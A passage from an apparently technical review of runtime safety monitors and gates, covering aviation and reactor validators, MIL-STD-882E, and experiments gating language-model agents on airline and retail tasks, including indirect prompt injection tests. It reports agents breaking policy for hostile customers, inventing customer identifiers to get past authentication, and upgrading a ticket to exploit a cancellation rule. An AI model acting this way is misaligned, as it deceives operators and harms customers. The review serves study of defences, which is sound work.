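For a reactor that needs its protection system about twice a year for 50 years, Zhao and colleagues suggest an ε of 1 in 10,000, which gives a 99% chance of no failures in the reactor's lifetime. If pA is 1 in 1,000 and pB is 1 in 100, the bound is then about 11 in 100,000, eleven times the product of pA and pB. An ε of 1 in a million would lower the bound to 1.1 in 100,000. Zhao and colleagues find that for some values their method is less pessimistic than their earlier ones, and that successful tests improve its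 result more.

### A perfect check of the wrong thing

A validator that enforces its rule perfectly can still give wrong results if the rule is wrong, as the reversed approval rule was.

Littlewood and Rushby give the example of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled several times in succession in May 1997. Its monitoring software treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as evidence of a fault in a data bus, which carries information between the aircraft's systems. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor reset the bus, and the main instrument displays went blank for a while as the pilots were trying to recover. The monitor followed its rule correctly, so a proof that its code matched the rule would not have found the problem.

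In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped on a flight to London because the tanks that supplied them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge was generating the right commands for the fuel pumps but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers may have done this to prevent false alarms.

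They argue that a check on how the fuel was distributed between tanks would have given a much earlier warning, and probably few false alarms. More generally, they recommend taking a validator's rules from the argument for why the whole system is safe rather than from the requirements for the agent's software. Critical software usually meets its requirements, so the more serious faults are often in the requirements, and a validator that checks the same requirements will miss those faults.

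### Harm from needless interventions

The reset on Flight 903 was a needless intervention at a dangerous moment. The bound on missed failures does not cover harm from such interventions, so Littlewood and Rushby account for it separately. They multiply the rate of each kind of failure by the harm it causes and add the results.

Suppose the drone's validator needlessly aborts 1 landing in 10,000, and 1 in 100 of these aborted landings does harm. This adds a risk of 1 in a million per landing. The bound on missed failures was 10 in a million, so the total is 11 in a million. The risk for the agent alone is 1,000 in a million, so the validator is clearly worth having.

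However, a validator can intervene needlessly at any time, not only on a demand. Suppose it also interrupts 1 flight in 100 for no reason before the landing, with the same 1 in 100 chance of causing harm. This adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm per flight, ten times the bound on missed failures.

Littlewood and Rushby think a 1 in 1,000 chance that the validator is imperfect is already low enough to be very useful against misses. If a needless intervention could do serious harm, they say the chance may have to be as low as one in a million, unless tests show that even an imperfect validator would rarely intervene without cause. The requirement is much looser when the validator only asks pilots to check the fuel system. These calculations leave out how false alarms affect people's responses to later alarms.

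### When a better agent makes the vehicle less safe

A simpler method is to measure a validator's coverage, the share of dangerous situations in which it prevents an accident. An engineer could then estimate the accident rate by multiplying the share it misses by the rate at which the agent gets into danger. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) tested whether this method still works after the agent has had more training.

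The agent in Terrosi and colleagues' study was a neural network that learned to drive in CARLA, the simulator that Bansal and colleagues also used. The validator had its own lidar and used no machine learning. It estimated the distance and relative speed of objects ahead and made an emergency stop when necessary. The team saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on 2,400 trips, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations.

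They first let the network drive without the validator until it crashed or reached its destination. Then they replayed each trip with the validator, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. The validator could therefore prevent crashes but could not cause any. These are the results for the second and fifth versions, in crashes per kilometre:

| Traffic | Version 2 alone | Crashes prevented | Version 2 with validator | Version 5 alone | Crashes prevented | Version 5 with validator |
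|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 73% | 0.130 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 | 74% | 0.192 | 0.55 | 60% | 0.220 |

Without the validator, version 5 was safer than version 2 at every level of traffic, but with the validator it crashed more often. With twice as many vehicles, it had 26% fewer crashes alone and 18% more with the validator. An engineer who assumed that the coverage measured with version 2 still applied to version 5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the actual average was 0.174.

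An invented example shows how more training can make a network safer alone but less safe with its validator. Suppose the network alone would cause 80 frontal crashes, all of which the validator prevents, and 20 side collisions, none of which it prevents. After more training, the network would cause 10 frontal crashes and 25 side collisions. Total crashes fall from 100 to 35 without the validator but rise from 20 to 25 with it. Having fewer of the easy cases lowers the validator's coverage but cannot make the vehicle less safe. The vehicle becomes less safe only if the network also gets into more situations that the validator handles badly.

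The experiment shows that the effect is possible, but not that it is common. Terrosi and colleagues used one validator and one course of training, and even their best network drove very badly. They give no margins of error, and in normal traffic the two versions with the validator differ by only 4%. Training also helped overall, since the first version had 0.228 crashes per kilometre with the validator in normal traffic. Nobody appears to have published a replication.

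Engineers do not have to repeat a proof like those of Hobbs and colleagues when they change the agent, but coverage measured before retraining may no longer be valid afterward. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to reassess the agent and validator together after every change.

Littlewood and Rushby's bound also holds when the agent changes, because it does not use the coverage. But it would not have helped much here. The validator was certainly imperfect, so the bound on the vehicle's crash rate would have been the network's own crash rate. That rate fell between versions 2 and 5, while the vehicle's actual crash rate rose.

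*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes three measures for the whole system:

- Safety gain is how much safer the system is with the monitor than without it.
- Residual hazard is the danger that remains compared with an ideal agent.
- Availability cost is how much useful operation the monitor prevents.

For the simulated car in normal traffic, the safety gain fell from 0.38 to about 0.17 crashes per kilometre between versions 2 and 5, mostly because the network caused fewer crashes by itself. The residual hazard, which is the figure that matters to someone in the car, rose from 0.120 to 0.125.

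The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) also recommends evaluating a monitor inside the system it protects. It cites research in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that separate tests of the software had missed.

Adding monitors can make a system safer but less available. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested several kinds of monitor on a system that uses camera images to land aircraft. Combining different kinds gave a safety gain close to the sum of their separate gains, which suggests that they mostly caught different errors. Each added monitor also reduced availability further.

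### How MIL-STD-882E treats software

The Department of Defense does not rely on failure probabilities alone to assess software. Its standard describes the probability that a single software function will fail as difficult to determine at best, and says that historical data cannot supply it. Engineers instead combine the severity of the possible accident with the amount of control the software has. There are five software control categories:

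1. Autonomous: the software controls hazardous equipment, and nothing else can detect a problem and intervene safely in time.
2. Semi-autonomous: the software controls hazardous equipment, but independent safety mechanisms have time to detect a problem and intervene. This category also includes displays that tell an operator to take immediate action.
3. Redundant fault tolerant: the software issues commands that something or someone else must complete, and there are several independent protective mechanisms for each defined hazard.
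4. Influential: the software gives an operator safety information, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting on it.
5. No safety impact.

"Autonomous" therefore describes how little can stop the software, regardless of how intelligent it is, so even a simple timer that fires a rocket motor could be in the first category.

The criticality matrix turns the category and severity into an index:

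| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the minimum amount of analysis and testing, which the standard calls the level of rigour. At index 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. At index 2, they need not analyse the code, and at index 3, they need not analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires no analysis or testing.

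If nothing can stop the drone's agent from flying out of its permitted area and hitting someone, the agent is in category 1. The accident would be catastrophic, so the index is 1. If the engineers add one independent validator that can intervene in time, the agent fits category 2 better than category 3. The index is still 1, so the validator has not reduced the work required on the agent.

To reach category 3, the engineers need more than one safeguard for each hazard. To keep the drone from leaving its area, they could use a gate that checks every flight command before releasing it, plus a separate device with its own satellite receiver that stops the motors and opens a parachute at the boundary. They would need similar protection against the drone's other hazards. The agent's index would then be 2, and the engineers would no longer have to analyse its code. This could matter a great deal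 if the agent is a neural network, whose behaviour comes mainly from training rather than from instructions an engineer can read.

A single validator makes more difference when the worst accident is critical, such as one that could cause permanent partial disability but not death. In that case, moving the agent from category 1 to category 2 raises the index from 1 to 2, and category 3 would raise it to 3.

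The validator also needs analysis, because under the standard anything that engineers add to control a catastrophic or critical hazard can itself be a safety-critical item. If the validator is the only safeguard against a fatal accident, it would probably be in category 1 or 2, so its index would be 1 and the engineers would have to analyse its code. The same is true if it only displays a warning that an operator must act on immediately. This is reasonable if the validator is small. Littlewood and Rushby describe a similar arrangement in aircraft guidelines, where a system that needs the highest level of assurance, A, can combine a main program at level C with a monitor at level A.

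A lower index does not mean that accidents have become rarer. The standard states that the criticality matrix "is not an assessment of risk". If the required work is not done, engineers must record the software's contribution to risk as High at index 1, Serious at index 2, Medium at index 3 or Low at index 4. The program manager then decides whether to pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

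Organisations can also change the levels if they have approval. AEDC, a test centre of the US Air Force, treats Serious software risk as High. This changes how the centre manages the risk, but the software is just as likely to fail.

The FAA's *AC 450.141-1* (2020), an advisory circular from the US civil aviation regulator, reproduces the control categories, so they are also used outside the military. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, report that the Department of Defense amended the standard in September 2023 to address harm to civilians, and that a working group had since identified 62 gaps in it. They describe plans for a new edition if the department approves it.

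When additional safeguards lower the agent's index, engineers may analyze the agent less and leave more faults in it. Accidents become rarer only if the safeguards prevent more harm than the omitted analysis would have, and the matrix contains no information about whether they do.

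## Experiments with language-model agents

Researchers can test whether a gate prevents more harm than it causes by running the same agent with and without one. Most of these experiments with language-model agents simulate customer service. In τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, the agent works for an airline or an online shop, and a second language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools that read and change a database.

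### One call through a gate

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) traces one request through its gate. A customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a reservation, which the policy allows only if the customer has not flown any part of the trip.

1. The agent looks up the reservation, then proposes a call to the cancellation tool that contains the reservation number and a reason.
2. The gate intercepts the call before it reaches the tool. It takes the reservation number from the call and consults its own record of earlier calls, which contains only the lookup.
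3. The gate provisionally adds the proposed call to this record and tests the result against the relevant rules. One rule says that before any cancellation, the agent must have checked the same reservation and found no flown flights. The record contains no such check.
4. The verdict is to block the call, so the tool does not run and the reservation stays as it was.
5. In place of the tool's result, the agent receives a message that identifies the broken rule and tells it to check for flown flights first.

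The agent makes the check, which finds none, and proposes the cancellation again. The record now satisfies the rule, so the gate allows the call and then adds the tool's result to the record. If the tool returns a reservation that is still active, the system stops the job, because the rules depend on the tools working as described.

The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* read booking details from the airline's database instead of a record of calls, which helps when the customer gives false information. In one test, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy prohibits. Agents with gates handled the case correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them did so in at most 1 of 16.

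If one of these gates crashes, the call goes ahead. The crash therefore doesn't block acceptable work, but it could let through a cancellation that the gate exists to prevent.

### Small checks that raised the success rate

*Reason Less, Verify More* reports that a gate made an agent more useful as well as safer on τ²-bench's airline tasks. The cancellation tool in these tasks will cancel any existing reservation, even when the policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool had reported an error, so the agent had no sign that anything needed fixing. Blocking the forbidden change keeps the database correct, and if the right response was to refuse the customer, the agent may not need to do anything else.

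The main experiment used GPT-4o mini, a cheap and fairly old model, on 50 tasks with five attempts at each. Four gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4 to 21). The share of tasks that the agent got right on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something. A repeat with 15 new attempts per task gave almost the same gain in success rate.

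An audit compared each block with the benchmark's reference solution. It included a fifth gate, on basic economy fares, that was not part of the main set:

| Gate | Blocks | Correct | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be allowed | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Basic economy fares | 18 | 15 | 3 |
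| Number of passengers cannot change | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The baggage gate was deterministic and wrong 95% of the time. With all five gates in place, removing the cancellation gate lowered the success rate by 2 points, while removing any one of the other four raised it by 3 to 6 points. Those four include the passenger gate, which made no false blocks. Some of these differences may be due to chance. However, even a correct block does not help complete the task if the agent then gets stuck. In one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five attempts.

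A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but nobody repeated that run, and the lower end of the confidence interval for the improvement is close to zero. The gates also appear to have worsened this model's results on three tasks. In the retail half of τ²-bench, where the tools already reject forbidden changes, a set of gates lowered success from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop was within the margin of error and came largely from a bug that blocked corrected calls. If a company can build the rule into the tool, adding a separate gate may therefore do little to raise task completion.

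The gates make no model calls, so they should add little delay. It is less certain whether the gain would carry over to new tasks, because the researchers wrote the gates with the test tasks in mind. They also did not test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have worked as well.

### Rules about the order of actions

In 2025, Wang, Poskitt and Sun introduced AgentSpec, an early system for writing rules for language-model agents. Each rule has a triggering event, conditions to test, and a response if the test fails. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by code-writing agents, and that each rule took milliseconds to check.

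Kamath and colleagues compared AgentSpec with their own system, Agent-C, on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. They also included DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges each call. The "followed policy" columns give the share of tasks with no violation, and the "completed" columns count only tasks that the agent finished without one:

| Model | Check | Retail: followed policy | Retail: completed | Airline: followed policy | Airline: completed |
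|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 38% | 26% | 35% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77% | 10% | 69% | 17% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84% | 37% | 79% | 39% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53% | 100% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | None | 92% | 71% | 71% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100% | 74% | 100% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | 93% | 77% | 70% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80% | 100% | 44% |

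Both rule-based systems did much better than the language-model judge. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C but let violations through in about a fifth of them. Kamath and colleagues say AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to the state of the tools, such as who owns an order. However, they translated the policy into AgentSpec's language themselves, and its makers might have written better rules.

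With the two stronger models, the gains in completed tasks were small. The safety benefit was clearer when the customer was hostile. In one such test, a customer wanted a refund sent to a PayPal account instead of the card used for the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to do this, although its instructions prohibited it. Without a gate, Claude complied with the hostile customer in 5 of 17 retail cases, and GPT-5 did so in about 4% of runs. With Agent-C, neither model complied in any run.

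Agent-C also handles violations differently. With an open model, it checks each tool call as the model writes it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C goes back to an earlier point and makes the model write something else. With closed models such as GPT-5, it has to reject the whole call and ask again. Kamath and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3-8B. The model completed 42% of retail tasks with the first method and 37% with the second, and the first method used up to 40% fewer input tokens.

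Tasks with Qwen3-32B took an average of 333 seconds without a check, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard. These times cover whole conversations, so they include any extra work the agent did after a check blocked an action.

### Using a verified plan to recover

When the gate blocks an agent's action, the agent may be unable to find an alternative. Soteria, a system by He et al., gives it a plan that software has already checked.

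The agent's model writes a plan as a set of steps with conditions for choosing between them. For example, a cancellation plan might look up the reservation, work out its age, and cancel only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours. An automated prover then checks that every tool will receive valid inputs, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy. It would reject this plan because the plan never checks whether any of the flights have already been flown. After each rejection, the model receives an error message and can try again, up to eight times. If no plan passes every check, the agent uses the best one available and receives warnings about the rules that the prover could not confirm.

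The agent sees the plan's remaining steps as it works and may depart from them, but the gate still checks every call. The plan can also include actions that a gate cannot force an agent to take, such as reading a file back after writing it.

He and colleagues tested four models on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench and 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involves long jobs with files and other software. Here are the results for the strongest model and one of the cheaper ones. Where there are two figures, the first is all completed tasks and the second is those completed without a violation:

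| Model and tasks | No gate | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, airline | 48%, 34% | 60%, 50% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, retail | 27%, 20% | 24%, 19% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Toolathlon | 12%, 2% | 2%, 0% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, airline | 64%, 52% | 62%, 56% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | 54%, 47% | 45%, 38% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 30%, 12% | 28%, 9% | 19% |

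Soteria had no violations in any test. It usually completed at least as many tasks as the agent without a gate, but on Toolathlon with Opus 4.6, total completion fell from 30% to 19%.

Much of the large retail gain probably comes from the plan rather than the gate. Without a plan, Opus 4.6 made the required change to an order in only 57% of the tasks that needed one. In one case it looked up everything it needed for an exchange and then transferred the customer to a human. With a plan that specified the change, it made the change every time. The plan makes Soteria a better agent, but the retail gain is only weak evidence of what a gate does by itself.

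Another test better isolates the gate's effect. With verified plans but no gate, Gemini 3 Flash completed 62% of airline tasks, and only 38% without a violation. Adding the gate, which blocks unsafe calls, removed all the violations and left total completion at 62%.

Most of these figures come from one attempt per task. He and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 mini five times on the airline tasks, with three planning attempts instead of eight. Soteria completed an average of 50.8% of the tasks and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals, so Soteria's advantage could be chance, at least for this model. AgentSpec still allowed an average of 4.4 violations per run.

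The plans took a median of 0.5 seconds per conversation turn with GPT-5.4 mini and 2.7 seconds with Opus 4.6, and about 8 seconds at the 99th percentile. They also raised the cost of an airline task with Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80. The gate itself added almost no overhead. With it, the median step took about 1 second instead of 2.5 because the agent wasted less time on mistakes.

### What a perfect score means

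The 100% scores for Agent-C and Soteria are less impressive than they look. Both teams turned a written policy into formal rules and counted violations of such rules. A gate that blocks every rule-breaking call will score 100% on its own rules unless it has a bug.

He et al. describe a run without a gate that shows how the rules can differ from the policy. A customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. He et al. say the policy does not permit this workaround, but the benchmark gave the run full marks because the right reservations ended up cancelled. Soteria's gate would have made the agent check for flown flights first. But one of its rules allows the cancellation of any business-class reservation, so an agent that upgraded the ticket, looked it up again and made the check would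 satisfy both of the gate's cancellation rules.

He and his colleagues wrote 98 rules for the three sets of tasks, which took a few hours per set. While auditing the results, they corrected some rules and added missing ones. This is sensible engineering, but a company would have to find such mistakes without a benchmark's answers.

### Instructions hidden in data

People other than customers may also try to misuse an agent. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions, such as "forward this file to the following address", in an email or web page that the agent will read.

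*ActGov* tested its gate against such attacks on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn is harder for a gate because the agent often needs information from outside sources to do its job. GPT-5.5 drafted the rules using half of the attack cases, people reviewed them, and the researchers tested them on the other half. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent, the results were:

| Benchmark | Gate | Completed, no attack | Completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
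|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn | None | 76.7% | 72.9% | 8.6% |
| AgentDyn | Rules made for AgentDyn | 60.0% | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| AgentDyn | Rules made for AgentDojo | 10.0% | 7.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | None | 87.8% | 83.9% | 6.1% |
| AgentDojo | Rules made for AgentDojo | 75.5% | 71.3% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | Rules made for AgentDyn | 22.4% | 30.2% | 0% |

The gate stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. The drop varied by model, and when there was no attack, Qwen3.6 Flash completed as many AgentDyn tasks with the gate as without it. Rules made for one benchmark blocked most of the legitimate work on the other. A company that gave its agent new tools could face the same problem until it updated the rules.

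The rules also became stricter when the researchers left out human review and let weaker models write them. Attacks still succeeded less than 1% of the time on AgentDyn, but when there was no attack, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed only 28% to 32% of the tasks. Mistakes in these rules were mainly false blocks, which a company would notice sooner than missed attacks.

The value of such a gate depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that 1 task in 1,000 contains an attack and that the AgentDyn figures apply. In 1,000 tasks, the gate would prevent about 0.08 successful attacks and leave about 167 more tasks unfinished. For the gate to be worthwhile, a successful attack would have to do about 2,100 times as much harm as an unfinished task. That could be true of an agent that can empty a bank account, but probably not of one that books meeting rooms. If every task contained an attack, the required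 ratio would be less than 3.

### Robots and probabilistic monitors

Language models can also control robots. Dantas and colleagues report that AgentSpec's rule checks eliminated all hazardous actions in one test of embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. They also describe a method that checks a robot's plan before the robot starts, examining a few actions at a time for missing prerequisites, wrong positions and redundant steps. Examining five actions at a time worked best.

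A fixed rule can only catch hazards someone has described. ProbGuard, from a group that includes AgentSpec's creators, learns from records of past behaviour instead. It groups situations into states and estimates how often each state leads to each other state. This produces a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. ProbGuard uses the chain to calculate the chance that the current state will end in a violation.

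Suppose a household robot has left a pan on a hot hob and gone to another room. In past runs, over each minute, the robot came back and turned off the hob 20% of the time, something caught fire 10% of the time, and nothing changed 70% of the time. If p is the chance of an eventual fire, then

p = 0.1 + 0.7p,

so p is 1/3. A monitor that intervenes above 20% would act now, before anything has gone wrong. A fixed rule could also prevent the fire by stopping the robot from leaving the kitchen with the hob on, but only if someone had thought to write it.

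Such a monitor can be deterministic too once its estimates and threshold are fixed, but the estimates themselves are uncertain. They come from past runs and may no longer hold if someone retrains the robot or moves it to a different house. They also aren't useful in situations that the records don't contain.

Dantas and colleagues report that ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% in simulated tests of household agents. This result does not show whether ProbGuard is better or worse than AgentSpec, which scored 100% in a different test. In autonomous driving, ProbGuard gave warnings up to 15.8 seconds before a violation, with no false alarms. A gate that judges only the next action cannot give this much notice. A system could use both methods, with fixed rules for known dangers and predictions to alert a person early.

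### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, 2026), which also used τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, reports the least encouraging result. The agents ran on two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Checks intercepted up to 94% of the actions that broke the policy, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The checks also made conversations longer and used more computing power, an overhead Sah calls the verifier tax.

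Dantas and colleagues call this the most significant finding in research on enforcement. They summarize it as 94% of unsafe actions blocked and fewer than 5% of tasks completed. However, 94% is the highest interception rate, while completion was below 5% in most settings, so the two figures may not describe the same runs.

Sah identifies two problems. First, agents rarely recovered after a block. GPT-OSS-20B recovered 21% of the time in simpler tasks, and recovery was close to zero in complex retail tasks. Second, agents invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication requirement, so many tasks that looked successful were unsafe.

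Model size alone does not explain the gap, though the models may still differ in how well they use tools. Kamath and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are much more capable than Sah's models, but they also tested Qwen3-8B, which is smaller than either of Sah's, on the same family of tasks. With Agent-C, Qwen3-8B completed 42% of retail tasks and 39% of airline tasks without a violation, compared with 11% and 12% without a gate.

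The content of the rules probably matters more. Agent-C checks that the order belongs to the customer, so an invented identifier fails. A rule that only required an identifier would accept an invented one, and the agent could then complete the task unsafely. The stricter check prevents this, but the agent still has to ask for the customer's real details.

The feedback an agent receives after a block may also help. Soteria's gate identifies the missing step, and the plan shows what comes next. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, the agent also received a reason for each refusal, and the experiment did not separate the effect of this message from that of the block. However, there is only weak evidence that better feedback is decisive. In Kamath and colleagues' tests, AgentSpec returned an error message after a block, and Qwen3-8B still completed 29% of retail tasks without a violation.

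Some tasks are also easier than others to complete correctly after a gate blocks a call. If a customer requests a forbidden cancellation, blocking the call may leave the database in the correct state. But if a customer wants a legitimate exchange and the agent has skipped authentication, the agent must still identify the customer and then finish the exchange. A set of tasks with many improper requests will therefore make gates look better than one with many long, legitimate jobs.

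Differences in scoring explain only part of the disagreement. *Reason Less, Verify More* counts a task as a success if the final database is right, even if the agent broke a rule, so its 42% is not comparable with Sah's 5%. But Kamath et al. and He et al., like Sah, require both safety and completion, and they report much higher figures. The teams may have counted different things as violations, since each wrote its own rules.

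Running Sah's two models with Agent-C's rules would help to separate these explanations. Until then, the verifier tax is best read as a warning that an agent can finish almost nothing safely even when the interception rate is high. The other experiments show that this is not inevitable.

### How far to trust these results

Dantas and colleagues used GRADE, an evidence-rating system that originated in medicine, to rate the evidence for nine principal claims in their survey, including the verifier tax. Seven claims received the lowest rating, Very Low, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

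They also rated the risk of bias as low in 6 of the 38 studies, moderate in 14 and high in 12. The other 6 made no claims they could rate. AgentSpec and the verifier tax study were in the moderate group. The main search ended in May 2026, so the ratings do not cover *Reason Less, Verify More*, *ActGov* or Soteria. None of these three has an independent replication, and all come from the people who built the systems.

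The low ratings apply mostly to figures such as completion rates, so a company should not expect its own agent to improve by 12 points because GPT-4o mini did. The ratings do not cast doubt on a working gate's ability to block a call that breaks its rules, which follows from how the gate works.

The benchmarks are also a poor sample of real work. *Reason Less, Verify More* says that a suitable test for gates needs, among other things, tools that permit forbidden changes, rules that software can check against stored data, and tasks that are likely to lead the agent to break those rules. The researchers looked for a second benchmark that met all their conditions and found none. Choosing tasks to suit the gates can also inflate the results. On eight tasks with many of the errors that the gates prevent, the gain was 30 points instead of 12.

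Studying recorded runs would be cheaper than studying live agents, and AgentDojo's makers have published more than 36,000 runs. But *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* points out that rules about earlier events need reliable information on where data came from. If a recording shows that an agent sent a file to an address but not whether the user or a malicious email supplied that address, nobody can tell whether a rule about trusted addresses would have blocked the right call. Like Ray's ungated logs, a recording also cannot show how the agent would have responded to the block.

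Another weakness is that He and colleagues simulated the customers, using the same model for both the agent and the customer. Real customers may give up after a second refusal, supply the wrong booking number, or find a loophole that no model would try.

The experiments count violations without weighing the harm each would do. He and colleagues found that most violations on Toolathlon came from agents writing files without first reading them or checking the result. Each such lapse counts as one violation, the same as cancelling a ticket that the customer had already used. A gate could therefore prevent most violations without preventing most of the expected harm.

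## Systems in service and accident reports

Since 2014, the US Air Force has flown F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a validator that takes control from the pilot and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to fly into the ground. The agent being checked is a person, which ASTM F3269 allows. Fighter pilots sometimes pass out during hard turns or lose track of which way is up, and then they cannot pull up themselves.

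### How the Air Force system decides

According to Hook and Skoog, the software measures the aircraft's motion and predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre, allowing for uncertainty. It also prepares a simplified terrain profile and works out whether the aircraft needs to evade the terrain. If so, the software runs an integrity check, commands the manoeuvre, alerts the pilot and records the event.

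Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, explains that the software continuously compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain profile from elevation data stored on board. When the two touch, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times normal gravity) until it is clear of the ground.

The height that this takes depends heavily on speed. For an aircraft diving at an angle γ and a constant speed v, a 5 g pull-up loses a height of

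(v²/g) × ln[(5 − cos γ)/4],

where g is 9.8 m/s². In an invented example, a fighter dives at 45 degrees and 200 m/s, and takes 1.5 s to roll upright. It loses about 210 m during the roll and 290 m during the pull-up, so the recovery must start at least 500 m above the ground. At 400 m/s, the same recovery needs nearly 1,600 m.

A trigger at 1,600 m would protect both aircraft, but it would also often interrupt safe flying. Air Combat Command requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Needless interventions could spoil a mission and lead pilots to distrust the system. The pilot can also override it, according to Defence Blog.

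The F-22 has a cruder version. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* explains that the F-22's software uses a minimum altitude chosen by the pilot as a floor, while the F-16 and F-35 versions adjust to the terrain. A fixed floor works well over the sea but not over mountains, where a floor high enough to clear the peaks would rule out flying in the valleys, and a lower one would not protect the aircraft from the peaks.

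Auto GCAS is largely independent of the pilot's senses. In cloud, a pilot may stop feeling a gradual bank because the inner ear gets used to the motion, but this does not affect software that works from measurements and stored terrain heights. The system is much less independent of the aircraft. Thuloweit describes it as an application that runs on the flight control computer, so a fault there could disable both the validator and the controls it needs. A wrong position or an error in the terrain data could also make its output wrong.

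In May 2016, a trainee flying an F-16 over the south-western United States lost consciousness while practising a combat manoeuvre. He woke to hear his instructor repeating "recover" over the radio and saw the ground approaching fast. Auto GCAS had already begun to roll the aircraft upright. After about a second of confusion, he pulled up as well.

The Air Force is also working on a combined system that prevents collisions with other aircraft. Thuloweit says the combination lets the air-collision software account for the ground. This addresses the danger Hobbs and colleagues described, in which a recovery function steers the aircraft away from one hazard and into another.

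### Counting the aircraft saved

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which helped develop Auto GCAS, officially credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This count, from AFRL's undated summary *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, appears to be later than another AFRL count of 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, in which the most recent save was in July 2020.

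Each save is a judgement about what would have happened without the system, and official bodies do not always agree. Popular Science compared how the Air Force Safety Center and Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, classified three incidents involving F-22s:

| Incident | What Auto GCAS did | Safety Center | Lockheed Martin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Mexico, December 2016 | Sounded an alert | Save | Not a confirmed save |
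| Alaska, June 2020 | Took control | Save | Save |
| Pacific, March 2021 | Took control | Save | Not a confirmed save |

In the Alaskan case, which is the clearest, the pilot was disoriented in cloud, and the aircraft was upside down and diving at about 600 mph when the software took over. The aircraft was about 2,600 ft above the ground when the recovery ended.

In the Gulf of Mexico, the pilot heard the alert at 1,540 ft and pulled up without further help. The aircraft was descending at 9,400 ft per minute and would have reached the artificial 1,000 ft floor in about 3 s and the water in about 10 s. The Safety Center called this a save because the pilot was disoriented and would probably have gone through the floor or hit the water. Passing through the floor would not itself have damaged the aircraft, and nobody can know whether the pilot would have noticed the dive in the roughly seven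 seconds between the floor and the water.

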